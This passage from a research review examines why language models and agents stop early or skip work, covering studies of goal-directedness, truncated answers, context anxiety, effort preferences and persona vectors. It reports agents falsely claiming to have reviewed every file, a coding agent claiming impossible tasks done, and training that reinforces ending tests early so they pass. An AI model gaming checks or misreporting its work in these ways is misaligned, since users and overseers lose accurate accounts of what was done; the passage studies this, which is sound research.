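Training therefore makes the early exit more likely and, on average, makes genuine attempts less likely, even though two of them succeeded. Without the early exit, the genuine attempts would have averaged zero.

Ending the tests early takes less work than writing the program, but training reinforces it because it passes more often, and would do so even if it took more work. The model is shirking on tasks where it could have written the program, because it has left assigned work undone and would do more under a better grader, which meets all four conditions in section 1. On tasks where it could not have written the program, it is hiding a failure.

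## Language models that stop early or skip work

A user who receives an incomplete answer rarely knows why. The model may have lacked the skill, reached its output limit, or treated the task as impossible, or its operator may have chosen a low effort setting. Any of these can look like shirking. To tell them apart, researchers need to estimate how much the model could have done.

### Comparing a task with its parts

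Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, split tasks into parts, measured how well a model did each part alone, and calculated how well it should do the whole. They then compared this prediction with the model's actual score:

*GD* = (actual − random)/(full use − random).

*GD* stands for goal-directedness. *Actual* is the model's average score on the whole task, *random* is the average score from choosing actions at random, and *full use* is the score the model should reach if it used all its relevant abilities. A *GD* of 1 means the model used those abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

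In one task, the model was given three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Suppose two blocks are 8 and 8.5 centimetres high. After one reading of each, the model will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging 16 readings of each reduces this to about 4%.

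To find the full-use score, the researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each time adding errors from that record to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random pairs average 15 centimetres and the simulated towers average 17. A model whose real towers average 16 then has a *GD* of 0.5. If its towers average 17, its *GD* is 1, even if perfect measurement would give 18, so measuring badly does not lower a model's *GD*.

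The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers despite distractions and random errors, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and their shortfall was within the margin of error.

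Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then built a poor pair of towers from its single readings. It evidently understood what the task needed. The researchers checked separately whether the length of the text explained the drop, and it didn't.

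However, a model may have each skill but find it hard to combine them. The researchers' logs suggest that this was rarely the problem, since the models nearly always had the right plan. But in three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a nudge before all the models reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best. The method also assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks. If it holds back there too, its estimated ability will be too low and its *GD* too high.

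Models may also have learned to finish quickly or keep their answers short, for the reasons in section 7. Everitt and colleagues compare such background goals to an animal's need to save energy. These goals would explain why a model takes too few measurements, but the model would still be able to take more.

### Encouragement, tips and threats

If a model is holding back, encouragement might improve its performance. In the tower task, Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The first instruction raised its performance and the second lowered it, especially with five blocks. Neither instruction contained new information about how to build a tower, so by the test in section 1 the change is evidence of shirking. The change was modest, though, and the encouraged model still did much worse than its measuring ability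 predicted.

In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that models tend to do better when people threaten them. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested this later that year in a report subtitled *I'll pay you or I'll kill you, but will you care?* They added threats or offers of tips to difficult multiple-choice questions in science and engineering. Neither made a significant difference on average, but models did much better on some questions and much worse on others, with no way to predict which.

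This is weak evidence that models don't hold back effort. Answering a multiple-choice question depends heavily on knowledge, and a model that doesn't know the chemistry can't earn the tip. The offer also isn't much of an incentive, since the model never receives the money and its training may not have rewarded it for responding to such offers. A better test would offer the tip for a long, tedious task that the model could certainly do.

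### Answers with parts missing

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, used tasks of this kind. They asked GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model to explain several topics in quantum mechanics, list at least eight problems in making AI safe, or write a 1,000-word essay. They then repeated the requests, adding an instruction to be as detailed, exhaustive and lengthy as possible. The table gives some of the results.

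| Model and request | Words, ordinary request | Words, told to be exhaustive | Missing from the ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, quantum topics | 313 | 552 | 2 of 5 topics |
| GPT-4o, list | 299 | 269 | 3 of 8 items |
| GPT-4o, essay | 326 | 988 | 67% of the length |
| DeepSeek, quantum topics | 152 | 414 | Some required parts |
| DeepSeek, essay | 130 | 712 | 87% of the length |

GPT-4o's essay is the clearest case. Both requests specified 1,000 words, so the instruction added to the second contained no new information about length. The model wrote a third of the requested length the first time and nearly all of it the second, so neither inability nor an output limit can explain the short version.

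The other results are harder to interpret. The DeepSeek model still fell almost 300 words short when pressed, so it may have been bad at judging length as well as inclined to stop early. GPT-4o's list became shorter when Ma and Liu asked for more detail. They also made the models' word choice more random in the second condition, so the added instruction was not the only change. They used only three kinds of request, too few to support their conclusion that laziness is pervasive.

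A model may also leave out parts of a task because it can't keep track of many instructions at once. Ma and Liu cite a 2024 study by Keno Harada and colleagues, who found that the chance of following every instruction falls roughly exponentially as the number of instructions grows. If a model follows each of ten instructions 90% of the time, and its lapses are independent, it follows all ten only about 35% of the time, so most of its answers would leave something out even if it never held back effort.

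Forgetting is a less likely explanation. In a separate experiment, Ma and Liu gave models 12 facts and rules, followed by up to 200 conversation turns filled with irrelevant text. The models retained the facts far better than the researchers expected, and a model that stops after 326 words has much less to remember.

### Files that the agent never opened

Skipped reading is harder to notice than missing paragraphs. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, retells a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who asked the coding agent Claude Code to go through each of 80 files, flag any problems and fix what it could. The agent reported that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full write-up, but the user found that it had opened only 11.

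This is a secondhand account of one user's experience, and it gives no details of the files or settings. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested the same behaviour systematically in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five jobs, such as checking a billing service for security flaws or reviewing a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused. This left 1,140 runs.

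The researchers compared each agent's report with the record of what it had read. They counted a file as opened if the agent, or any helper agent it started, had seen at least one line unique to that file. By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. A second language model read the reports and classified their claims. The researchers had also planted defects in the files to test whether the skipped reading mattered.

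| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

Skipping files can be the sensible economy described in section 1 rather than shirking, as when an experienced reviewer searches for a few telltale phrases and safely ignores the rest. But these agents had instructions to review every file, and those that skipped some missed more of the defects. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 2% of the time when they had not.

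All the files for each job fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, so a limit on input can't explain the skipping. A general inability to open every file is also unlikely, because every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in at least 18% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 47%. But the rates varied greatly between jobs, so a model may have managed the easier ones and been unable to organise a review of the largest.

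In a further experiment with six Claude and GPT models, the agents opened every file more often when the researchers required them to give parts of the review to helper agents than when the researchers forbade it, although the difference was not clear for one of the GPT models. In the main experiment, several of the agents could use helpers whenever they liked. Many therefore had a way to cover more files and didn't use it.

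For Claude Opus 5, though, an operator's setting may be responsible. Smyth and colleagues note that the model seems to start helpers only on request, and cite a user's bug report that Claude Code gives it a hidden instruction to do this. Similar settings could have affected other models, because the researchers ran the proprietary ones in their makers' own software. But the agents skipped files in four companies' programs, so a single setting is unlikely to have caused the whole pattern.

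In 409 runs, the agent described the job correctly and then explicitly and falsely claimed to have done it. These claims help to rule out misunderstanding, because an agent that thought a sample was enough would have had no reason to say it had read everything. The agent was not refusing either, since a refusal is open. These runs come close to meeting all four conditions for shirking, though there is some doubt about whether each model could have covered the larger jobs.

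More capable models within the same family were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Requiring helpers didn't improve honesty either. In the Claude family, a larger share of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading when helpers were required. In the GPT family, almost all incomplete reviews were misleading with or without helpers.

Smyth and colleagues developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and chose large, nested collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore do not apply to agents' work in general. They found that current agents often skip tedious reading when there is a lot of it, which is also when a user is least likely to check.

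*The Compliance Gap* (2026) proposes a way to separate what an agent does from what it says about it. Its benchmark tests whether agents follow a procedure that the user sets, such as opening files one at a time. The compliance gap is

gap = (rate of saying it complied) − (rate of actually complying).

If an agent claims to have followed the procedure in 90% of runs but followed it in only 40%, its gap is 0.5. An agent that never follows the procedure and never claims to has a gap of zero. The measure therefore detects misleading reports, but we still need the agent's actual rate of compliance to know how much work it skipped.

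Inability explains some false reports better than shirking does. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed "extremely difficult or impossible" tasks, including a request to change code that didn't exist. Claiming to have completed an impossible task can be a lie, but it isn't shirking, because nobody could have done the task.

### Stopping on weak evidence

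An agent may also stop early because the software around it uses an unreliable test for whether the job is finished. Many agents work in a loop in which the model takes a step, the software tests whether the work is complete, and the model continues if it isn't.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) compared several such checks on artificial tasks, like looking up a value or ranking items. Liu introduced faults, for example by removing one of the required answers or replacing the evidence with a record about something else. The simplest check, which looked only for a declaration that the task was complete, wrongly accepted 252 of the 288 faulty cases. Asking the model to check its own work led to the same 252 errors.

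Liu's alternative requires the agent to cite a recorded result for every part of its answer. A separate program confirms that each record exists and concerns the right item, then recalculates the answer from the records. If any of these steps fails, the agent has to keep working. The program accepted none of the 288 faulty cases.

In a second experiment, agents started from unfinished work that they could still complete. When an existing controller decided whether to stop, 40 of 66 runs stopped without adequate support for the answer. With Liu's check, none did, but the totals imply that the number of runs that reached a properly supported answer rose only from 26 to 31. When the agents had to continue, most of those that would have stopped early still failed to finish within the limit of four decisions and three more tool calls.

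If the model had been capable enough and had lacked only persistence, the number of finished tasks should have risen much more. The model also only partly controlled when it stopped, because the existing controller had shortcuts that accepted many answers without calling a model. Most of these early stops are better explained by a lax check and limited skill than by shirking. The stricter check used about 4,700 more tokens per run, so an operator may have a reason to keep the lax one.

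### Reasoning that shrinks as puzzles get harder

Some models also seem to give up on difficult puzzles. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of language models that reason at length before answering. They tested the models on four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

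As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning. Beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero, and near that point they began to write less, although they were well within their length limit. A person who spent less time on a harder problem might seem to have given up.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with the language model Claude Opus listed as co-author. One objection was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. At about ten tokens per move, listing them would take some 330,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. Some models wrote that they were cutting the list short to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models could write one.

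Lawsen also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three. The study had counted failures to solve these versions as errors. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the objection about impossible puzzles is correct.

Neither objection explains all the results. A list of moves for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi would take only about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size. They also failed at small, solvable river-crossing puzzles. When Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the steps for solving the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks as before, which suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out a long procedure without a mistake.

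A second reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025), supports this. The researchers let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so the models never had to write the whole list at once, but they still had trouble at around eight disks. But on the river-crossing puzzle, the models could solve versions with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible ones.

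Even a low error rate makes long puzzles very hard to complete. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of completing ten disks without a mistake and less than a 2% chance of completing twelve. Under the quitting rule in section 4, such a low chance of success would be a reason to stop early. But nobody has shown that the models estimated their chances. They may have written less because their training contained few examples of solutions this long.

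Systems built from language models have since gone much further. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making more than a million moves without an error. They asked a small model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several of its answers. The model could evidently make the individual moves, but it needed other software to organise the work and catch mistakes. That makes missing skill a better explanation than shirking for most of the 2025 failures, though the shrinking reasoning remains unexplained.

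### Rushing to finish before space runs out

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, described a clearer case in September 2025, when it rebuilt Devin around the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model tracked how much of its context window it had used, and its estimates of the remaining space were very precise but consistently too low. When it estimated that it was near the end, it summarised its progress, took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished, even when it had plenty of room. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

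Reminders in the instructions helped, but Cognition had to place them at both the beginning and the end. The company also enabled a version of the model with a context window of a million tokens, but limited its use to 200,000. The model stopped rushing, even though it had no more usable room than before.

This rules out a real shortage of space and shows that the model could do the work. The difference was its estimate of how much space remained. If that estimate had been right, hurrying might have been sensible, because a rough but complete answer is often more useful than half of a careful one. The model was responding to the opportunity cost described in section 3, but its estimate was wrong.

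The model was shirking by the four conditions, because it misjudged its resources and not the task. This shirking is excusable, like that of a student who misreads the clock and rushes the last exam question. The word "anxiety" isn't needed to explain the behaviour, since a program with no feelings would do the same if it had a rule to shorten its work when its estimate of remaining space got low. The evidence is informal, because Cognition described what it had seen while building a product and did not publish counts.

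### Complaints about Claude Code

Sometimes a model does less work because its operator has turned its effort down. Nolan reports that in April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in chipmaker AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. Laurenzo concluded that the tool had become "lazy" and was ending its reasoning early, avoiding responsibility and choosing the easiest fix instead of the best one. In the audit, the number of files it read before editing had dropped from 6.6 to 2.0.

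Boris Cherny of Anthropic replied by pointing to two product changes, which vibecodehq describes. On 9 February, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason instead of giving it a fixed budget. On 3 March, it lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, which Cherny called the best balance of quality, speed and cost for most users. Users could reverse both changes. Nolan writes that Anthropic later also blamed several programming problems, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

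As with the effort settings in section 1, a model is not shirking when it works at a lower default or follows an instruction to be brief. A customer may still get less work than before without knowing why, but their complaint is then against the company.

Adaptive thinking is less straightforward because Anthropic lets the model choose how long to reason, but the model's training determines what it chooses. If it stops too soon on a hard problem that it could solve with more thought, its learned policy is at least part of the cause. The audit compared one group's sessions over time while the product, and possibly the work, was changing, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Measuring that would require running the same tasks with one setting changed at a time.

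### When "lazy" means unskilled

*D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "lazy reasoning" for long passages of reasoning that lead nowhere, which looks like the opposite of low effort. Qwen3 models often wrote such passages on tasks that required several tool calls during a conversation, such as finding a record and then using it to make a booking.

To see what was in those passages, the researchers sampled 20 attempts at each task from the 8-billion-weight model and sorted its thoughts by whether they broke the task into parts, revised earlier ideas, checked results or drew conclusions. The model spent much more of its reasoning on revision, and much less on breaking the task down, than it did in mathematics or simpler tool tasks. The longer conversations in which this happened also tended to fail.

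Xu and colleagues say the models fall back on trial and error because they can't divide up a complex task, which would be a lack of skill rather than laziness. When the researchers joined simple requests into longer ones, accuracy fell as the number of parts grew. It rose when they gave the models explicit guidance on dividing up the task. Because the researchers had told the models how to proceed, the improvement doesn't show, by the test in section 1, that the models had been holding back.

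Xu and colleagues showed the 8-billion-weight model correct sequences of tool calls, had it break the tasks into steps, and trained it on the resulting solutions before applying reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the longer conversations rose from 33.0% to 63.8%. A version trained with an existing method that relied on rewards for correct tool calls scored 26.8%, so rewarding success was not enough to teach the model to plan.

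## Effort habits learned from human writing

A language model may copy its low effort from the writing of tired, busy people, which would make the cause indirectly biological (section 1). This is the hardest of the three biological explanations to test, because every leading language model has learned from human writing, so there is no obvious model without that influence for comparison.

### From a placeholder to an unfinished answer

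Human writing contains many admitted shortcuts. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) gives the comment "TODO: fix this properly" as an example of developers acknowledging a shortcut. Mathematics textbooks leave proofs "as an exercise for the reader". People on programming forums post part of a program and write "rest of your code here" in place of the remainder.

Suppose that in one kind of program, 5% of the functions contain a placeholder instead of working code. A model that predicts such programs accurately will give each function a 5% chance of containing a placeholder. If it writes 20 functions independently, the chance of at least one placeholder is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In practice placeholders would cluster, because a program with one looks like a draft, and drafts tend to contain several. Later training should teach the model to finish its programs, but only if the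 example answers are complete and the graders mark placeholders down.

Models pick up traces of human limits from text. When people can phrase something in a longer or shorter way, their choice seems to depend partly on which words come to mind first. According to *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), models show traces of this pattern after their first stage of training, although they produce words by a quite different process.

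Omissions in human writing do not always come from tiredness or laziness. An author may leave out a proof so that students can practise, and a forum user who writes "rest of your code here" is usually leaving out code the reader already has. If a model copies that line into an answer for someone who needs the whole program, it does less than the task requires, even though the person it learned from was neither lazy nor tired.

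Some newer shortcuts involve AI-generated code. *TODO* (2026) examined 81 comments in which developers mentioned both an AI tool and a shortcut. In 17, developers had put off testing, as in "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". A model trained on such files learns from both the generated code and the developers' comments about putting off testing it.

### The complaints about GPT-4

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, had become lazy. It refused some tasks and answered others with an outline for the user to fill in. As Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported, OpenAI replied that this "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix. OpenAI also said it had not updated the model since 11 November.

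If the model was the same, one suggested explanation was the date. ChatGPT's hidden instructions include the current date, and many people slow down in December. A model that had learned this pattern might do less work when its instructions included a December date.

Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo. Lynch gave the model the same programming task each time, telling it that it was either May or December, and collected 477 answers for each month. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December (Lynch's post gives no unit), a difference of 5%. A *t*-test, which compares two averages, gave *p* < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, so chance alone was very unlikely to produce so large a gap.

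Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, objected that answer lengths do not follow the bell-shaped distribution the test assumes. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Arawjo used a more suitable test and found no significant difference. CIO Dive reported that other users also had trouble reproducing the result.

The failure to reproduce Lynch's result matters more than the statistical objection, since a *t*-test is usually reliable on uneven data when the samples are this large. But a repeat would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as his, so a null result from a small sample would prove little.

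Even a real 5% difference in length would not show that the model did less work, because a slightly shorter program may do the same job. The difference is also far too small to explain the refusals. A better test would use many tasks and all twelve months, and count missing parts instead of measuring length.

In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said was meant to reduce "laziness". Ma and Liu suggest a cause unrelated to holidays. Raters may often have marked down long-winded answers during training, which would have had much the same effect as the length penalties in section 7.

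The evidence for the December story has not held up, but Blockworks' *Laze against the machines* still presented it as fact in 2026, adding that ChatGPT "can only have learned that behavior from its training data".

The excuses models give don't sound much like a tired person's. To catch models dodging requests for long texts, *LIFEBench* (2025) searched their answers for phrases such as "exceeds the capacity", "a single response" and "platform limitations". The list includes several apologies but nothing about being tired or busy. The researchers chose the phrases, so they could have missed other excuses, but these suggest the models were trained to describe themselves as products with limits.

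### Locating a trait inside a model

Better evidence about copying comes from inside the models. While a model produces text, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for directions in this activity that correspond to traits of character. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions to show a trait and under instructions to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

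*v* = mean activity with the trait − mean activity without it.

Adding a multiple of the trait vector *v* to the model's activity during later answers strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The researchers examined apathy among other traits, but an answer can sound bored and still be complete. To connect the apathy vector with shirking, researchers would have to strengthen it and count the parts of a task that the model then left out.

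In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to compare 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, with the Assistant, their name for the helpful character that a model adopts by default. In Llama 3.3 70B, "procrastinator" was among the five roles least like the Assistant. When they compared traits, "conscientious" and "methodical" were among the five most like the Assistant in Gemma 2 27B, and "disorganized" was among the five least like it.

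The contrast seems to come from human writing. Gemma's base model, which had completed only the first stage of training, organised the roles in almost the same way as the finished model. However, the base model was processing answers that the finished model had written, so the comparison shows that the base model could already distinguish the roles, but not how often it would have played them.

Human text gives a model both procrastinators and careful reviewers to imitate, and later training favours the reviewers. A model might still slip into a less diligent character partway through a job. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from the Assistant persona, but mainly in conversations about users' emotional troubles or the models' own nature. The models stayed close to it in coding conversations, where many complaints about unfinished work arise.

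Researchers can also adjust diligence directly. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) changed the strength of a feature associated with conscientiousness. On a teamwork test, the model scored 0.43 with the feature weakened, 0.61 normally and 0.63 with it strengthened. Most of the change came from weakening the feature, but weakening almost any useful feature might lower the score.

Such directions may also have broader effects than their names suggest. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), a vector meant to increase persistence raised measured persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and measured autonomy by 1.29. It mostly made the model act without consulting the user, which is different from sticking with a hard job.

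### Saying "I give up"

Some models use despairing language when they fail. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models unsolvable number puzzles and told them up to seven times that their answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. In the longest version, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a rating of 5 or higher, and its responses included "I give up". For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%.

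To find the source of the frustration, Soligo and colleagues compared the base and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo by having each continue the same partly written answers. The three base models expressed similar amounts of frustration. Later training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the opening was calm, 6% of the finished Gemma's continuations became highly frustrated, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo.

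Copying people is not the whole explanation, because the finished models differed from one another more than the base models did. The models apparently learned the despairing phrases from human text, and later training determined how often they used them. When Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on just 280 pairs of answers, each with a calm answer to prefer over a frustrated one, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%.

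The ratings measured emotional language rather than effort, and giving up on an impossible puzzle isn't shirking. A model can also sound frustrated without doing worse work. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), rejecting a model's answers made it sound more frustrated and break rules more often, but it was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

### Giving models the choices that people face

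The accept-or-refuse experiments in section 2 measured how much work people would do for a reward. A language model that faces a similar choice and picks the easier job might be avoiding work that is hard for it, or it might be giving the answer a person would give. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes that evidence of a model's own emotion would have to track the model's history and circumstances, not just the emotional concepts in human text. This standard also suits effort, where it would require a model's choices to depend on what a task demands of the model, even when that differs from what would tire a person.

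Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, came closest to the human experiments. They had 20 models choose between a task and a version of it twice as long, and then do the one they chose. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Each model made 900 choices. For the same amount of text, models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This tendency was stronger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine that always reasoned before answering.

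The models avoid creative tasks less than tedious ones of the same length, so the preference is not simply for less text. Wang and colleagues also doubt that developers trained it deliberately, since customers want AI to do tedious work. But only the tedious tasks had right answers. A model that sorts or converts each item correctly 99% of the time has a 45% chance of getting 80 items all right and a 20% chance with 160. Training a model to avoid mistakes could therefore lead it to choose the shorter list even if it had no aversion to work. Researchers could check this with a task that is tedious but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying one word many times.

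Wang and colleagues didn't test base models or people for comparison, so their results can't show whether the preference came from human writing. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) did compare models with people in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, their motivation for more than 1,300 tasks. The models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher, and one model's explanation for its low rating of counting to a billion was the task's "repetitive and time-intensive nature".

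The researchers then asked 162 people how motivated a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of humans and at 0.39 with what they expected of AI. People expected humans to be motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter and AI systems not to be, but the models rated their own motivation as high. Imitation easily explains that rating, whereas a model's own effort or experience can't, since a language model can't walk a dog. Nahum and colleagues did not test which stage of training produced the ratings.

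Models that were told a task was futile and that there was "no point in trying hard" wrote less and did worse. This resembles discouragement in people, but a model that follows instructions might treat such a remark as permission to do less.

If a model weighed effort against reward, as in the equation in section 2, a better reward should produce more effort. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, to find out which it preferred. They then gave it writing tasks and told it that a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Judges who could not see the offer compared the model's work for outcomes it had ranked high with its work for outcomes it had ranked low.

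| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high, or ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged to perform well, or not | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models produced better work when asked to, but offering them an outcome they preferred did not improve their work. The third result fits imitation, because the quality of the work depended partly on the kind of writer the model was told to be. "World-class" may also have worked as a hint to do better.

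Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a grid. Neither promising payment nor telling the models to behave like a human changed their performance significantly. But the tasks left little room for effort to matter. The models already got every addition right, and they counted the zeros correctly only 27% of the time, probably because they lacked the skill.

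Several studies measured a model's effort by how much reasoning it wrote. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that two models wrote more on problems that took people longer, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91 within six kinds of task. This could happen without the models copying people, because a problem with more steps takes more work for anyone. The pattern isn't general, since *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no such correspondence in tasks with made-up words.

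Models also do not reliably avoid unnecessary work. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), tasks that models could solve at every effort setting cost up to 42 times as much on average at higher settings as at the lowest. A person who disliked mental effort would presumably stop after solving an easy problem. But developers train models to work hard at high settings, so this result may only show that training can outweigh any reluctance.

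Training a model on human behavior does not guarantee that it will persist with goals as people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested models with an experiment that measures how reluctant people are to abandon a goal. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as reluctant as people, and GPT-5 was more so. But Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, switched goals more often than the task required.

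Models have preferences about work, and these sometimes affect which job they choose. So far, imitation or error avoidance explains these choices better than effort being a burden to the model.

### How to separate copying from reward

Programs that never learned from human text also learn to do nothing, as the car in section 5 did, so human writing isn't necessary for inaction. Human writing could still be the main cause in language models. The clearest test would be to train matched models on text with and without low-effort examples, then give them the same reward training.

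Researchers would prepare two sets of training text of the same size. One would keep its placeholders, skipped proofs and promises to finish later, and the other would have the completed work in their place. Deleting the unfinished programs and proofs instead would also remove useful knowledge, and the second model might then do less because it knew less. The researchers would train two models on each set, rewarding one for complete work alone and the other for complete work with a penalty for length. Before comparing the four models, they would check that each could do every part of the test tasks.

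| Which models leave work unfinished | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Those trained on low-effort text, under either reward | Copying |
| Those with the length penalty, whatever the text | Reward |
| Only the one with both low-effort text and the penalty | Copying, strengthened by reward |
| All four | The training method, or other habits in the text |

The timing of the comparison would also matter, because reward training can only strengthen behavior a model already shows occasionally. Suppose one model leaves a placeholder in 1% of its attempts and the other in 0.01%. In 16,000 attempts, the first would produce about 160 placeholders for a careless grader to reward, and the second only one or two. The second model might develop the same habit much later, so researchers would have to follow both throughout training instead of comparing them once.

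A smaller version would start from existing models. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained matched models that differed in whether they had learned to leave tasks unfinished, though their purpose was to test an auditing method.

Another pair of models could test whether human tiredness matters. One would learn from text where people had left placeholders, and the other from text where a script had inserted the same number at random. Both would probably learn to leave placeholders. But people are more likely to skip the parts they find long or dull. If the first model also skipped mainly those parts, while the second left gaps anywhere, the first would have learned something about human effort as well as a phrase to copy.
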